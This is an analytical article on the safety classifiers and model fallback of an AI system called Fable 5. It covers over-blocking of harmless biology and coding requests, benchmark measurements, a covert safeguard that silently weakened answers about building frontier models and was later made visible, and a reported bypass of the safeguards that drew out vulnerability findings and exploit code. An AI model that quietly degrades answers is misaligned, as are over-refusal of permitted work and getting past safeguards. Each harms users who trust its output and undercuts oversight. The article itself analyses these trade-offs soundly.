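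| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

When a system administrator gets a fallback while analysing logs, the safety margin is the cause, and a more accurate classifier could fix that. It wouldn't help a penetration tester with a signed contract, whose work is also harmless, because Anthropic's rule blocks her request and the classifier can't reliably check the contract.

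Falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing makes a wide safety margin easier to defend. Under the rule from the section on thresholds, if a miss is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the system should block anything with at least a 0.1% chance of harm. If an answer from Opus 4.8 makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, a miss becomes 9,990 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold drops to about 0.01%. The argument is much weaker for people who need Fable 5's additional ability, because for them a fallback may be nearly as bad as a refusal.

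### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and the model had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

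Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models makes more cautious claims about the risk than the breadth of the block might suggest. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but found this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

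Legitimate and dangerous biology can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm could describe their work in similar terms. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted that many of the blocked queries would be harmless. It says waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

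The strength of this defence depends on the alternative to the launch. If Anthropic would otherwise have delayed the model, biologists lost little, because they could use Opus 4.8 either way, and people in other fields got a better model sooner. Biologists lost a lot if Anthropic could instead have launched with a classifier that distinguished coursework from weapons research. Anthropic had a much less restrictive classifier two months later, which makes it plausible that the work needed time, but also means that better training could have prevented many of the blocks in June.

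Anthropic has published some evidence that the safeguards resist attack. A bug bounty for the cybersecurity classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Neither result isolates the effect of the wide margin. Outsiders would need a comparison of the same classifiers with a wide and a narrow margin to calculate how many misses the wide margin prevented in exchange for the extra false alarms.

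### What users ran into

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback on 10 June. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took over when its reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what types of cancer there are. The switch came with a notice that the safety measures might flag normal content.

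Professionals had similar trouble. Claburn (2026) reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz found the word "cancer" flagged as a biosecurity risk. Another user filed a bug report because Fable 5 would not help edit the résumé of an application security architect.

Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, got a fallback on the first turn of nearly every Claude Code session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said that the model had not read any files or used any tools before the fallback. IlSoftware.it reports that several observers suspected that the system also screened users' past conversations and profiles. Anthropic's classifiers screen stored memory, so memory about disease research could explain a block on a greeting, but nobody has published a confirmed cause.

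The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo called the frequent blocking of medical questions "deeply wrong" and pointed out that Anthropic had benefited from open research (quoted in Reece, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

#### A test with 120 exam questions

Complaints show which mistakes happened but not how often, because few people post about a question that got a normal answer. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a short report without a named author, gives some error rates. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and sent each separately to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code.

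| Subject | Blocked with Fable 5 | Blocked with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered every question, so the blocks almost certainly came from Fable 5's additional safeguards rather than from how the tester asked.

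The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because it depends on the choice of subjects. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it would be 57%. The report emphasizes that school biology did worse than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test also covered only one version of the classifier, which Anthropic could change at any time.

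Even so, 15 blocks out of 15 is strong evidence that the system blocked most school biology at the time of the test. This fits Anthropic's account that it had set the classifier to block nearly the whole subject, so the blocks were not failures to make a fine distinction between teaching and research.

#### What benchmark scores show about fallback

Organisations that compare models had to decide whether to count fallback answers from Opus 4.8 towards Fable 5's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with the fallback answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

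| Vals AI test | With fallback answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, while the science score fell by nearly 38 percentage points. The lost points came from questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the test. The same numbers support Anthropic's argument for fallback, because someone asking these questions with fallback on would still have got a correct answer 93% of the time.

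Fallback seems to reduce performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of extended work by agents, the system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. When Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks that Fable 5 had handled alone, it passed 15.8%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not account for the whole difference.

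David Kasten of Palisade Research told Business Insider that the safeguards were a good-faith attempt to reduce risk. But he also warned that if the strongest public model often passes requests to a weaker one, the public and policymakers may underestimate what the strongest models can do.

### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, which Anthropic described on page 13 of a 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help in building frontier language models, such as designing training infrastructure. According to the original text, quoted in Willison (2026), the system would let Fable 5 answer but make the answer less effective, without switching models or notifying the user.

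The rest of the passage, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists possible methods. The system could change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activations or use a small set of additional trained parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's reason was that its model could speed up the work of other developers, whose systems might pose similar dangers without similar safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. In the system card, Anthropic argued that enforcing this rule with classifiers would avoid helping the developers most willing to break it.

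The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools for his research without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

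Howard's objection applies to any restriction on AI research, visible or not. Lambert objected partly to the secrecy, and Anthropic conceded that point late on 10 June. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity.

#### Why a visible safeguard can raise more false alarms

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it originally hid the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. When Anthropic announced the change, it told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers,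 but it did not estimate how many.

The trade-off is plausible, but counting false alarms understates the harm of hidden ones. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another model, but someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work, or publish a benchmark result that is too low. They also can't report the error, so Anthropic would lose the feedback it needs to correct the classifier. If a hidden false alarm does ten times as much harm as a visible one, a visible safeguard could raise up to ten times as many false alarms without doing more harm.

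Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. Anthropic kept it, and the safeguard still covers a narrow set of tasks, including the design of specialised AI chips. The later model Opus 5.5 has a similar safeguard.

### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

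Anthropic played down the finding, reporting that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the researchers had entered the safety margin without reaching anything uniquely dangerous. Anthropic still trained a new classifier against the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

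Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That recall is high, but it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks other techniques. The company also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Many people use Fable 5 mainly to write software, so this affected a large group of users.

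By Anthropic's account, programmers got more false alarms so that the system would block something several other public models could already do. The direct gain in safety was probably small. The change may still have been worthwhile, because Anthropic developed it with a government that had been restricting the model, and programmers were better off with a few more fallbacks than with no access. A known way past a safeguard can also lead to a more serious one. Neither reason shows that the coding requests now being flagged are risky.

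Claude Opus 5, a later model that Anthropic released in July, falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### The August biology update

For its 7 August update, Anthropic rewrote the constitution it uses to generate training data for the biology classifier. The company described the permitted uses in much more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

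Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Doctors and nurses should also get more help with clinical tasks. The June questions about protein and cancer are clearly permitted. A nursing student's question about a drug made from ricin is harder to classify, because it is educational but also concerns toxicology, which Anthropic still treats as dual use. Virology and molecular design remain restricted too, and the company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

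#### What Anthropic published about misses

The 85% reduction covers all fallbacks, including the correct ones. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, two of them for harmful requests. The new one would produce about 150, whether it flagged both harmful requests or missed both.

Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Its announcement doesn't report recall before or after the change, or any results from attacks on the new version. Publishing an overall recall figure for each version would allow a proper comparison and reveal little to attackers, though describing individual weaknesses could help them.

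Without that figure, one can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a smaller margin. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless from dual-use requests, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to narrow the margin. Of the two changes, only the narrower margin would normally let through more harmful requests.

The classifier had blocked nearly every question about biology, so much of the reduction in refusals could well have come without missing more harmful requests. It didn't need to block questions about giraffes to catch requests for help with a pathogen. This is a reason to expect few additional misses, but only measurement would confirm it.

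### Who bears the cost now

By October 2026, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, both used visible fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users of the company's apps see a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. Biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8.

One flag can affect more than one answer, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, the next request may set off another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation and they choose what to do.

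Developers who build on Anthropic's models have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, customers whose requests are flagged get the outright refusal that fallback was supposed to avoid.

#### Paying for a blocked request

Whether a blocked request costs money depends on when the block happens and which classifier caused it.

| When the classifier intervenes | Charge |
|---|---|
| Before any output, for biology, distillation or frontier AI development | Billed |
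| Before any output, in other categories such as cybersecurity | Free |
| After the answer has begun | Input and any text already written |

If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately, at Opus rates, but gives a credit towards the cost of Opus processing the conversation from the start.

At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 20,000 tokens of text and history would cost about 20 cents if Anthropic charged for all the input. That is trivial for one person but not for a company running thousands of them. Anthropic says charging for blocked requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, since attackers have to make many attempts. It applies the charges in the categories where its false-alarm rates were lowest as of September 2026.

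Anthropic hasn't published those rates, and they depend on what it counts as a mistake. A toxicologist developing an antidote would call a block on her request a false alarm. But under Anthropic's rules, dual-use toxicology requests are supposed to fall back, so the company could count the same block as correct and leave it out of its error rate.

The safeguards also affect people whose requests are never flagged. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms, and that it won't use the data to train new models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 under those conditions.

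#### Verified access

A classifier can't tell from a request alone whether the person asking has permission to attack a system or works in a secure laboratory. Knowing who is asking can change the decision without any improvement to the classifier. Suppose a request from an unknown user has a 1% chance of being harmful, which means odds of 1 to 99. If verified users are a hundred times less likely to intend harm, the odds fall to 1 to 9,900, or about 0.01%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the system should block the unknown user and answer the verified one. (This assumes that nobody has stolen the verified account and that the person doing the checking made no mistake.)

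Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens restrictions on security work in some Opus models, including Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for internal research, with safeguards that allow more biology work. A verified drug company can therefore use a stronger model than a verified penetration tester, unless the tester's organisation belongs to Project Glasswing, whose partners have access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities.

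OpenAI's planned programme for vetted life-science customers of GPT-5 makes a similar division in biology. A large company can assign someone to complete either application, but a student or independent researcher with equally harmless questions may have no organisation to vouch for them.

More people may need verification as ordinary models improve. Anthropic does not use fallback for biology on Opus 5, which it considers less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.5 now fall back to Opus 5.
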